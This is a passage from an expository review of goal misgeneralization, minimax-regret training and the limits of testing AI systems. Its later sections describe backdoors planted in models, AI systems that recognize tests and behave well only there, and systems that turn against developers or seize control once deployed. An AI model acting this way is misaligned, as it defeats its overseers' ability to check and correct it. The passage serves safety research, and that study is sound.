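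Theorem 5.1 matters for anyone who hopes to solve the problem with a wider uncertainty set. Adding the hard pieces of code to the set separates the two goals, but if the engineer mislabels them in a predictable way, the training loss will favour the wrong one. A set that excludes the hard cases leaves the outcome open, while one that includes them with predictably wrong labels settles it against honesty. (Theorem 5.1 has conditions of its own. It holds for almost all environments with a single decision, where that decision affects only the reward and no one policy is best under every distribution.)

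The argument depends mainly on the premise of indifference. In the appendix, a training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may return either, however likely each is. The premise is easy to satisfy under this definition, since it describes what the developers know and not how the training algorithm behaves. But it supports only the conclusion that the developers cannot rule out the evaluation simulator, which might be very unlikely.

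Training algorithms have inductive biases, so they are almost certainly not about equally likely to return any capable agent, as a stronger and alarming reading of the result would have it. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, a developer must therefore know something about those biases or use a training signal that depends on more than the agent's behaviour, such as measurements of what happens inside the network.

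### Which goals training favours

Training many agents that differ only in their random seed shows how consistently the same training produces the same outcome. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in small mazes and tested them in over 10 million episodes. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, then put each in mazes with a yellow gem and a line of another colour. Most stayed competent, and a trained agent typically reached an object in about four steps, compared with 96 for a random agent.

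Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others the gem. The likely cause is the way computers store colour. Yellow is a mixture of the red and green channels, so an agent could recognize the yellow line in training by either one. Agents that used the green channel would go for the green line, and agents that used the red channel would go for the gem. The training reward was the same in each case. In a further run of 512 agents, some behaviours occurred only once, including one capable agent's strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line.

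Other research has found more regular patterns. Brown and Young, whose agents chose consistently between unfamiliar objects, also examined which features of the training goal the agents carried over. The agents moved through eight-by-eight mazes, gaining 1 for reaching the goal object and losing 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents learned a single goal, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes, and 96 more learned a second goal after the first. If an agent was rewarded for reaching red crosses, its training did not distinguish between "reach crosses", "reach red things" and "reach any object".

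The agents nonetheless resolved the ambiguity systematically. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Across the single-goal agents, shape tended to matter more than colour. The agents' preference was strongest for crosses and weakest for black, the colour of the maze walls. When an agent was trained in two stages on goals that shared a feature, such as a colour, it valued that feature more, and the new feature of the second goal less, than it otherwise would have. Swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

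Brown and Young then tried to predict the preferences from the training history alone. They gave each agent ten hidden numbers, one for each colour or shape, and simulated how reward for the training goals would push those numbers up or down. The simulation has 57 constants, which they fitted once for all their agents. These included 190 more that had trained with an irrelevant object in the maze. For an agent that starts with no preferences and learns one goal g, the value it will place on another object o is, as a fraction of the value it places on g,

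similarity(o, g) / similarity(g, g),

where the similarity of two objects adds up fitted similarities between their features. With the fitted numbers, an agent trained on red crosses values a black cross at about 69% of a red cross, and a red ring at about 25%.

This model predicted the preferred object in 79% to 88% of the pairs with a clear preference, depending on how the researchers treated episodes in which the agent reached neither object. When they fitted the constants to the single-goal agents only, the model still predicted the two-goal agents much better than uniform guessing. The regularities therefore carry over to training histories that the researchers had not used for fitting.

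These results are strong evidence against the view that training is equally likely to produce any capable agent, but they don't give a developer a guarantee. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one seed per agent, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that the seed can matter. In the yellow-line mazes, agents mostly followed colour over shape, while Brown and Young's agents tended to generalize by shape, so a bias measured in one setting may not hold in another that looks similar. Finally, Brown and Young fitted their constants to choices between objects that separated the possible goals, so a developer can learn the bias this way only if they can already build situations that distinguish those goals.

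A general principle would avoid that requirement, and simplicity is the usual candidate. In a 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, two participants in a summer school conjectured that training tends to select the simplest goal that fits. They reasoned that a simple goal fixes fewer of the network's parameters, so the settings that implement it occupy a larger region, and a search through the parameters is more likely to land there. "Go to the end of the level" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", so the conjecture is consistent with the CoinRun result. They had run no experiments. A commenter thought that the order in which a network learns things probably matters more, and the persistence of early preferences in Brown and Young's agents gives that view some support.

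Even if the conjecture holds, it leaves open which goal is simpler for a capable system. Honesty seems simpler in one respect, because predicting an engineer's verdicts requires a model of the engineer, including the engineer's blind spots, on top of knowledge about code. But the training reward directly measures agreement with the engineer, and a system that already models people well may need very little extra to predict one of them. Nobody has measured this for large systems. In the multiple-choice experiment, the simple rule won in several small models but lost in some of the larger ones.

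### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

A developer who cannot control which goal a system acquires might still hope to infer it by watching the finished system. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much this can reveal. They assume that the agent takes whichever decision has the best expected result according to its own model of the world, and that this model is right about the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results in that environment, and wants to know what the agent will do after a shift.

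Many models of the world fit everything the observer has seen but make different predictions about what happens after the shift. The observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative does better under all of these models. The observer must consider the worst of many possible agents, just as worst-case training considers the worst of many deployment distributions.

In their example, an AI system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40% of the training patients are at the better one, where treatment 1 always succeeded and treatment 0 succeeded half the time. The developers want to use the system for patients who take a drug that fixes blood pressure at the better level. Treatment 1 may not be better for these patients, because 60% of them would have been at the other level without the drug, and nobody has seen how such patients respond to either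 treatment once they take it. If treatment 0 would help all of that 60% and treatment 1 none, then treatment 0 is better overall by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the reverse is true, treatment 1 is better by 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. An agent would have behaved the same in training whichever of these it believed, so the observer cannot rule out either decision.

Their first theorem gives the exact condition for a shift that fixes a variable at a known value. In a simple case like this one, let q be the share of training situations in which the variable already had that value, and g the difference between the success rates of the two decisions there. The observer can rule out the worse decision only if

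q × g − (1 − q) > 0, that is, g > (1 − q)/q.

Since g is at most 1, this is possible only if q is above one half. A condition that held in one training situation in 10,000 is far too rare.

The bounds tighten if the observer has also watched the agent in environments where experimenters fixed some of the relevant variables. Samples of the inputs from the new environment also help, but not always enough. In a variant of the example where 90% of the new patients have the relevant blood pressure, the observer still cannot rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much of the agent's behaviour in the training environment is available, if all the observer knows is that some variable's mechanism will change, and not how. A developer who expects a shift but cannot describe it is in the same position.

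All of this assumes that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that pursues a proxy. With no assumption about how the proxy relates to the intended measure, behaviour again rules nothing out. They then assume that whenever the intended measure shows success, the proxy does too with probability at least α, whatever the decision or situation. The guaranteed advantage of one decision over another, on a scale from −1 to 1, is then at least

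α × (the share of training cases with the relevant condition in which that decision succeeded) − 1.

With α = 0.9 this gives −0.64 for treatment 1 and −0.82 for treatment 0, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 when the observer knows the goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that this approach covers only proxies that stay correlated with the intended measure after the shift. Even when they do, the formula guarantees little. In CoinRun, the share of training levels with the coin away from the right-hand end was zero, so the bound is −1 for any α, the same as for an observer who had never watched the agent.

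## Minimax regret over a space of environments

A developer who can generate CoinRun levels with the coin away from its usual place can search for levels where the current agent does much worse than it could, and train on those. This doesn't require inferring the agent's goal from its behaviour in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that an idealized form of this training rules out goal misgeneralization, and test practical versions in small mazes. This is probably the strongest positive result for worst-case training on this problem.

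### Levels that separate two goals

A level fixes everything about a task that can vary between episodes, such as the walls of a maze and the position of a piece of cheese. The level space Θ is the set of all levels considered. An agent's return in a level is the total reward it collects there, with later rewards counting slightly less. The first theorem uses returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V(π, θ) be the average return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal. The regret G(π, θ) is now the highest average return any policy can get in θ under that goal, minus V(π, θ).

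For a distribution Λ over levels, V(π, Λ) and G(π, Λ) are averages over the levels.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for a proxy goal there is also best for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy earns a return on the intended goal more than C below the best possible. In the paper's main example, a mouse should reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the top-left corner of the maze. A maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, because the mouse can satisfy the proxy by going to the corner and staying there, without reaching the cheese.

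The definition says "at least one" because a proxy may not determine much of an agent's behaviour. If walls cut off the corner, no policy can reach it, so every policy does equally well on the proxy, whether it fetches the cheese or stands still. The maze still counts as distinguishing because training in it penalizes standing still.

A proxy-distinguishing shift is an increase in the share of C-distinguishing levels, from α under the training distribution P to β under the deployment distribution Q. All other levels in both distributions are non-distinguishing. The worrying case has α near 0 and β near 1. In CoinRun, α was exactly 0.

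### What average-reward training permits

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return under P. No real training process finds the exact maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training may return any policy within a tolerance ε of the best average. They prove in their first theorem that if α ≤ ε, training may return a policy that, under Q, is optimal for the proxy but loses more than βC of the intended return.

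The proof constructs a policy that does what is best for the proxy in every level, and in distinguishing levels does so in a way that loses more than C.

1. In non-distinguishing levels this policy loses nothing, by definition.
2. In distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1.
3. Its average loss under P is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε, so training may return it.
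4. Under Q it loses more than C in a share β of the levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss exceeds βC.

Suppose 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels distinguish the goals, the tolerance is 1%, and pursuing the proxy goal loses more than 0.6 in return on each distinguishing level. Average-reward training may then accept a policy that loses more than 0.54 at deployment, over half of the maximum return. How likely this is depends on the inductive bias of the network and the training algorithm, which the proof leaves out.

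### What minimax regret guarantees

The alternative objective, minimax expected regret, is to

minimize over π the quantity max { G(π, Λ) : Λ any distribution over Θ }.

Minimax regret is worst-case training with regret as the loss and the widest uncertainty set the level space allows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues again assume that training may return any policy within ε of the best value. Their second theorem states that, for any deployment distribution Q over Θ, every such policy comes within ε of the best achievable return under Q.

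1. The policy can see which level it is in. A single policy π* can therefore be optimal in every level, by doing in each one whatever is best there.
2. π* has no regret anywhere, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.
3. Any policy that training may return therefore has regret of at most ε on every distribution over Θ, including Q.
4. π* also has the highest average return under Q, so a policy's regret on Q is exactly its shortfall from the best achievable return there. That shortfall is at most ε.

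With a tolerance of 1%, the agent loses at most 0.01 on any distribution over the level space, compared with more than 0.54 in the earlier example. The proof doesn't depend on the proxy, so the developer doesn't need to know which proxies exist. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best on every distribution over Θ has a worst-case regret of at most ε, so any method that protects against all shifts in the space must produce a policy with low worst-case regret.

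When the uncertainty set contained every distribution over inputs and labels, the worst-case regret of any classifier was 100%. The theorem avoids this because the reward function defines success in each level and the policy observes the level. The set therefore contains no two levels that look the same to the agent but require different behaviour.

### Two tolerances of 1%

A 1% tolerance is much harder to reach for worst-case regret than for average return. An agent can come within 1% of the best average return while failing completely in one level out of a hundred. To have a worst-case regret of 1%, it must come within 0.01 of the best return in every level, since the worst distribution may consist of a single level.

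Average-reward training could give similar protection if it met a stricter tolerance. Regret is never negative, so if average regret under P is at most ε′, average regret in the distinguishing levels is at most ε′/α. For that bound to be 0.01 when α is 1%, ε′ must be 0.0001. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, ε′ must be one ten-millionth. Minimax regret removes α from the guarantee but moves the difficulty into optimization, because training must find the levels where the agent does badly, however rare they are, and correct its behaviour there.

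The paper also covers the case where the search is imperfect. If, for every policy, the search finds a distribution whose regret is within η of the highest, the bound becomes ε + η. Suppose the agent's regret is 0.6 when the cheese is away from the corner, but the search finds nothing above 0.05. Then η is at least 0.55, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

### Searching for high-regret levels

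Practical methods for minimizing worst-case regret belong to unsupervised environment design. In 2020, Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed the regret-based form, a game between an agent that learns to collect reward and an adversary program that selects environments where the agent's regret is high. At an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the agent's policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) points out that an equilibrium always exists in finite games, but that training may not converge to it.

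Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two adversaries. Prioritized level replay (PLR) draws new levels from the training distribution P, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest estimates in a buffer of 4,096 levels, and the agent trains only on levels from this buffer. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the levels it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps edited levels with high estimated regret. The baseline was domain randomization, which trains on levels drawn directly from P and so maximizes average return.

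The adversary needs to know the best achievable return in each level. *TRACED* (2025) notes that nobody knows the best policy in complex environments, so existing methods use substitutes for regret. The maze experiments use two estimators. One subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has achieved there. The other computes the best return exactly with a graph algorithm, which is possible in a small maze and is used in place of better estimators that do not exist yet.

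### Three maze tasks

The tasks use 13-by-13 grids with randomly placed walls. For each task, one generator produces levels in which pursuing the proxy mostly serves the intended goal, and another produces levels in which it mostly does not.

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Levels that separate them | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | About 10% |
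| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, not 3 and 10 | About 10% |

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.00001 to 0.1, and also tried 0 and 1, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. Below the shares in the last column, agents trained with domain randomization did badly on this test. They still did well in ordinary levels, but in distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or hoarded keys, so they had kept their skills and were using them to pursue the wrong goal.

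The regret-based methods generally still worked at lower shares. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them generalized correctly at 1%, and some did so below that. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. With the paper's settings, training in the two cheese tasks draws roughly 1.6 million levels from P, so about 16 would be distinguishing at the lowest share. ACCEL's edits in these experiments never moved the cheese or the dish, so editing a distinguishing level usually produced another, and the buffer could fill with variations of a few rare levels. PLR can only replay levels it has already drawn, and PLR with the estimator based on past returns was the least robust combination.

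None of these methods reliably reached the theoretical ideal. When the researchers moved the cheese to 122 positions in one maze, some agents trained with the regret-based methods had blind spots, positions where they regularly failed to reach it.

Longer training with domain randomization might also help, since it should lower ε. In Cheese on a Dish with a distinguishing share of 0.1%, the baseline agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, they were still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

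### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the estimator based on past returns did worse than domain randomization. The agent collects keys, uses one to open each chest, and gets reward only for chests. Ordinary levels have ten chests, but distinguishing levels have only three, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return in them by chance. If it never does, the highest past return is low and so is the estimated regret, even where another policy would do far better. In the extreme case, an agent that always ignored the cheese would have zero estimated regret in exactly the levels that show its mistake, as if those levels were impossible to solve. ACCEL's greater freedom to edit levels seems to have made the problem worse by giving the biased estimates more influence over which levels filled the buffer.

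These estimates also have problems outside goal misgeneralization. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested common regret estimates on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task. The estimates correlated with how often the agent already succeeded, not with regret, so much of the training went into levels the agent had mastered. True regret worked well where the researchers could compute it, which supports the theory but not the estimates that current methods rely on.

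Rutherford and colleagues propose choosing levels by p(1 − p) instead, where p is the agent's success rate in the level. The score is highest at p = 1/2 and zero for levels the agent always or never solves. Training on high-scoring levels did better than the regret-based methods in four test domains, including on each method's own worst levels. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) also describes the score as a leading alternative to regret, which it calls impractical because the optimal policy is generally unavailable.

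However, the score can miss a misgeneralized goal. An agent that reliably runs past the coin has p = 0 in the distinguishing levels, so those levels score no higher than ones it has mastered. The method might still find them if the agent sometimes hits the coin by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had yet studied this approach for goal misgeneralization.

### When training contains no distinguishing levels

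At α = 0, PLR can't find a distinguishing level because the training distribution never produces one. The version of ACCEL described so far can't either, because its edits don't turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried other edits. One version ended each series of edits by moving the cheese to a random position or, in Keys and Chests, by choosing at random whether keys or chests would be scarce. With either estimator, ACCEL then filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even though P contained none, and could prevent goal misgeneralization. In another version, the last edit made a level distinguishing only with probability α and otherwise turned it back into an ordinary one. This did worse than the original version because it removed most of the few distinguishing levels that ACCEL found.

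Success in the zero-share case therefore depends on edits that can create distinguishing levels. The researchers knew that the cheese's position mattered and built an edit that changed it. A developer who did not know a system's proxies would need edits that happened to change the relevant feature, and an edit that only moves walls would never do so.

### How many distinguishing levels are enough

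The 10% threshold in two of the mazes looks high compared with an earlier result. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved how well the agents' goal generalized, without any search for high-regret levels. They didn't test any share between 0% and 2%, so their experiment doesn't show where the improvement begins.

In Shah and colleagues' experiment, an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse with cheese in a region around one corner of a maze, it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The maze experiments of 2025 included a similar test, in which the distinguishing levels only had cheese near the corner. Domain randomization did badly for every size of region, and the regret-based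 methods generalized correctly only in some cases.

The threshold also depends on how easily the network can pick up the proxy. In Cheese on a Dish, the network's input encoded the dish's position in six channels and the cheese's in one. When the dish also had only one channel, all methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even at small shares. The extra channels made domain randomization much more likely to misgeneralize but had little effect on the regret-based methods. A share such as 2% is therefore not a general rule, and a developer who cannot tell how prominent a proxy is to the network cannot work out the right share in advance.

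### Why worst-case return fails

A simpler objective is to maximize the agent's return in the worst levels, without comparing it with the best achievable return. This objective can fail to penalize a proxy goal when some levels are impossible, as the previous section showed, or merely hard for every policy. Suppose the best possible return is 0.2 in one level and 0.9 in all the others. A policy that gets 0.2 everywhere has the highest possible worst-case return, though it falls 0.7 short of the best possible in all the other levels. An agent that pursues a proxy and gets 0.2 in distinguishing levels would therefore count as optimal.

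Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this argument and tested it by replacing the regret estimate in PLR and ACCEL with the negative of the agent's return. In Cheese in the Corner, walls made the cheese unreachable in about 18% of ordinary levels. The adversaries raised the share of impossible levels in the buffer to around 80% for most training distributions. The agents failed in ordinary levels as well as distinguishing ones, probably because they rarely received any reward to learn from. The theory allows goal misgeneralization here, but these agents had not learned the skills needed for the task.

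### When the agent cannot see the level

Using regret removes impossible levels from consideration, but a related problem arises when the agent cannot tell which level it is in. In an example by Beukman and colleagues, two T-shaped mazes look identical, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for going the wrong way. If the mazes are equally likely, no policy can average more than 0, while an agent told which maze it was in would get 1. This irreducible regret of 1 is larger than any regret in ordinary mazes, where success earns 0.9 and failure 0.

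An adversary that maximizes regret will keep selecting the T-mazes after the agent has learned all it can from them. The agent may never see ordinary mazes, and its policy still has the lowest possible worst-case regret even if it gets lost in all of them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

Irreducible regret also weakens the guarantee against goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the bound on the agent's shortfall under Q becomes

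ε + (lowest achievable worst-case regret over Θ) − (lowest achievable regret on Q).

Suppose some levels look the same to the agent, so the worst-case regret over Θ cannot fall below 0.5. Suppose also that Q contains none of those levels and has no irreducible regret of its own. The bound is then ε + 0.5. An agent that pursues a proxy and incurs a regret of 0.5 in every distinguishing level is as good as any other by this standard.

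Beukman and colleagues repair the objective in steps. Their method first solves the ordinary minimax regret problem. It then fixes the agent's behaviour on everything it might observe in the levels the adversary chose, minimizes the worst-case regret over the remaining levels, and repeats until no levels remain. They prove that each step keeps the original worst-case guarantee and never raises the worst-case regret on the remaining levels. An agent that can tell a level apart from the ambiguous ones would therefore still have to improve in that level.

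In one test, the agent had to pull the right one of 64 levers. In some levels it could see which lever was right, and in others it had to guess, for rewards ten times as large. PLR with exact regret trained the agent almost entirely on the guessing levels, and the agent then failed even when the right lever was visible. The agent trained with the refined method guessed equally well and always pulled the right lever when it could see it.

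Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to produce irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. They expect it to matter more as regret estimates improve and tasks become more complex. Their algorithm also needs to know which observations could have come from the earlier levels, and determining this may be impractical outside small environments.

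### Coverage, search and feedback

The guarantee for an agent's goal rests on three conditions:

- Coverage: the uncertainty set contains the deployment distribution.
- Search: training can find the members of the set on which the current model does badly, and improve the model there.
- Feedback: in the situations that these members contain, the reward or label agrees with the intended goal.

The proof assumes coverage when it applies the bound for all distributions over Θ to Q. In practice, the relevant set is the levels that training can draw on, which may be much smaller than the level space as defined. In the zero-share case, Θ included mazes with the cheese elsewhere, but neither PLR nor the original ACCEL could produce them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that a developer can train in distinguishing levels after identifying them, and point to simulators and to AI models that generate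 environments.

The quantities ε and η measure how well the search works. In Keys and Chests, the search failed even though coverage held. The distinguishing levels were available and the reward was right, but the adversary underestimated the regret and rarely chose those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable AI systems will be better at finding or constructing such levels.

Feedback matters because the theorem applies to whatever reward is recorded in training. If the recorded return differs from the intended one by at most δ, for every policy in every level, the agent's intended regret is at most ε + 2δ, so small errors do limited damage. A large error in a few levels is more serious. Suppose that in one maze in 100,000, a software fault rewards the mouse for reaching the corner instead of the cheese. The fault would barely affect average-reward training. But a mouse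 that correctly fetches the cheese in that maze has high regret under the recorded reward, so a regret-maximizing adversary will select the maze repeatedly and train the mouse to go to the corner. The amplification that helps with rare distinguishing levels also applies to rare mistakes in the reward. In the experiments the reward was correct by construction, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual situations.

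## Why the deployment of capable systems is hard to describe as a set

In the maze experiments, the researchers wrote the programs that generated the levels and knew that the reward was right. Nobody has a generator for the situations that an AI agent will meet when it writes software, answers mail and runs errands on the internet for millions of people. According to the open-endedness argument, worst-case training therefore cannot protect the goal of such a system throughout its use:

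1. An uncertainty set protects a system's goal only if coverage, search and feedback all hold.
2. Deployment includes situations that developers cannot safely create in training, and others that arise only because of what the system does. Coverage fails there.
3. Some failures inside the set are too rare or too well hidden for training to find, and a system that recognizes tests may behave well only in tests. Search fails there.
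4. In some situations nobody can reliably tell good behaviour from bad. Feedback fails there.
5. Training on any set that developers can actually use therefore leaves part of deployment unprotected.

The conclusion is that good behavior outside the uncertainty set is not guaranteed, which is weaker than a prediction of failure. A system that had acquired the intended goal would behave well there too. The strength of the argument depends on how much of deployment is affected by premises 2 to 4, and on whether that share grows as systems become more capable.

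### Options that exist only in deployment

Suppose a company trains an agent to handle its payments. Mistakes with real money would be costly, so the agent practises on invented accounts. This can be enough if the invented accounts look exactly like real ones, because the agent then treats both alike. But the training doesn't cover deployment if the agent can tell the accounts apart and has a proxy goal that calls for different behaviour once the money is real.

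The forum post *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* gives a reason to expect a difference between testing and deployment that developers cannot remove. When developers test a system they don't yet trust, they have to limit the harm it can do. A useful deployment has to let the system affect the world, which gives it at least some ability to do harm. A sufficiently intelligent system could therefore tell whether it is in a test by checking whether the setting is safe or dangerous. It would only have to identify some real situations that offer a good opportunity to act against its developers' wishes.

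The problem is hard to measure for the same reason. Developers might compare the system's behaviour in a test and in an imitation deployment, but a capable system could recognize both as tests and behave well in both. Only data from real use would show whether it behaves differently in deployment, and developers cannot get those data without deploying it. The post adds that evidence of deployment builds up over time. A system that has been in use for months can look for the effects of its own release, which no test before the release can contain.

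In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the general problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to infer from safe inputs how a system will behave on dangerous ones, where it could seize control, and they cannot learn by trial and error if it does. He expects safe inputs to become scarcer as systems become more capable. A system that is very good at hacking may not be safe to run on most existing networks, and one that is very good at manipulation may not be safe to talk to. Other inputs are unavailable for practical reasons. Developers cannot show a system a world in which someone really has cured cancer, or give it thousands of practice runs at a task that takes many months.

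This part of the argument is stronger for some systems than for others. A model that only reads chest scans can only return a diagnosis, whether in a test or in a hospital. An agent with access to money, computers and people can do things in deployment that it could not do in a test, and the difference grows with its access.

### Situations that the system brings about

The guarantee of worst-case training assumes that the deployment distribution Q does not depend on the model, but a model's behaviour can change Q. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for this. For example, a news recommender changes its own inputs if it drives away moderate readers, whereas a crash predictor trained in summer faces a shift it did not cause when it snows.

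If Q depends on the model, we can write it as Q(θ). The guarantee then holds only if the set contains Q(θ) for the model that training selects. Records from an earlier model's deployment may provide little evidence about this, because that model caused different changes.

A shift that the system causes can also lower its loss. Suppose a recommender predicts clicks correctly for 90% of visits by one group of readers and 60% of visits by another, and each group makes half of the visits. Its accuracy is 75%. If its recommendations drive away most of the second group, so that this group makes only a tenth of the visits, accuracy rises to 87%, although its predictions are no better for either group. Worst-case training guards against distributions in the set with high loss, so it would not guard against this shift.

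Krueger and colleagues tested which training methods exploit such opportunities. In their simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, and its loss is the squared error. The intended solution is to predict 0 for both. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the expected error at the next step, so it lowers the total error if that variance exceeds 0.25. Learners that only reduced their current error almost never did this. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many learners and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often exploited the shift, although the loss function was the same as before.

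In a simulated news service, the outer loop made predictions more accurate but also made the readership and its interests change faster. It increased this drift only among learners with more than 60% accuracy, and below that level it caused less drift than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues infer that only relatively strong learners can exploit the opportunity to influence readers, which would make the problem grow with capability. They built this toy environment so that recommendations change readers, so the experiment shows that training can amplify such a shift, but not how often it does so in real services. Rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that none benefits from its own earlier influence, worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

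Krueger and colleagues stress that the shifts a system causes are not always bad. A good collision alarm changes its own data because the drivers it warns don't crash. An agent that repairs software is useful only because it changes the software. Developers therefore can't avoid the problem by training systems to leave the world unchanged. They would have to specify in advance which changes are acceptable.

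The system itself may also change. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI with largely benign motivations at release can develop widespread dangerous ones during deployment, and considers this the most plausible way for consistently adversarial systems to arise in the near future. If this forecast is right, a system may behave differently after release even if it was tested accurately beforehand.

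### Failures that no search finds

A set can include a situation that never occurs in training. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that good average performance is not enough for powerful systems, because a failure that is very improbable or occurs only on a new distribution could quickly do irreversible damage. One remedy is to train an adversary to look for inputs on which the system fails catastrophically, and then train the system on those inputs. The adversary may miss some of these inputs however long it searches. Christiano supposed, for illustration, that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A year of searching would then find 23 failures, and a search a thousand times faster would find only ten more. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so kinds of failure that the adversary did not find will occur in deployment.

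Christiano thought that guarantees might be achievable if they were limited to failures in which a system applies its intelligence to something harmful. He also considered the difficulty of worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with present methods might prove impossible.

One of his examples, which he called silly, is a system that behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody can factor with today's computers. The system could easily recognize the factors by multiplying them. An adversary can't produce them to trigger the failure in training, even though a set of all possible inputs would contain them. If someone builds a computer that can factor the number, the factors will appear in the world.

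Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved theorems based on this kind of asymmetry in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company can build in a "backdoor", a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with the secret key get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount. The classifier does as well as an honestly trained one on ordinary applications.

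The first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message comes from the holder of a key. A tester who can query both the original model and the altered one cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. The second construction hides the flaw even from a tester who can read the finished model and its training data. It applies only to certain simple kinds of network and alters only the random numbers used in training. Both constructions assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

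In worst-case training, an uncertainty set can therefore be correct and still be useless to a tester. Suppose an ideal training method produces classifiers that no small change to an input can fool. If an undetectable backdoor exists for that method, then there is another classifier that a small change can fool on every input, and no efficient test distinguishes the two. Even if the bank's uncertainty set includes all the slightly altered applications and the bank knows which ones it should refuse, it cannot find the failures with any efficient test.

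The theorems assume a dishonest trainer, so they don't show that honest training ever produces such a flaw. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what an attacker can hide. Suppose a hidden trigger enters a model only through the labels of its training examples. The training procedure has then learned a rule that distinguishes triggers from other inputs, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can recover the rule by rerunning the procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theorem.

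Kaneko's setting is closer to ordinary training, where nobody writes a secret into the weights. The theorem is only partly reassuring, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which Kaneko acknowledges an attacker can make hard to obtain. In the factoring example, a single example would reveal the trigger, but nobody can supply one. The theorem also assumes that the rule came from the labels, so it would not cover a capable system that settled on such a signal by its own reasoning.

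### Systems that recognize tests

Search also fails if a system behaves differently when someone is searching. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that a model's mentions of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in one training run. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn described a very small training run meant to reduce scheming, in which a system pursues hidden aims. Mentions of being tested increased even though the researchers had removed the examples that mentioned a test. He also cited a rise that Anthropic reported during the training of Claude Opus 4.5, and concluded that developers should expect this by default when they train models with reinforcement learning.

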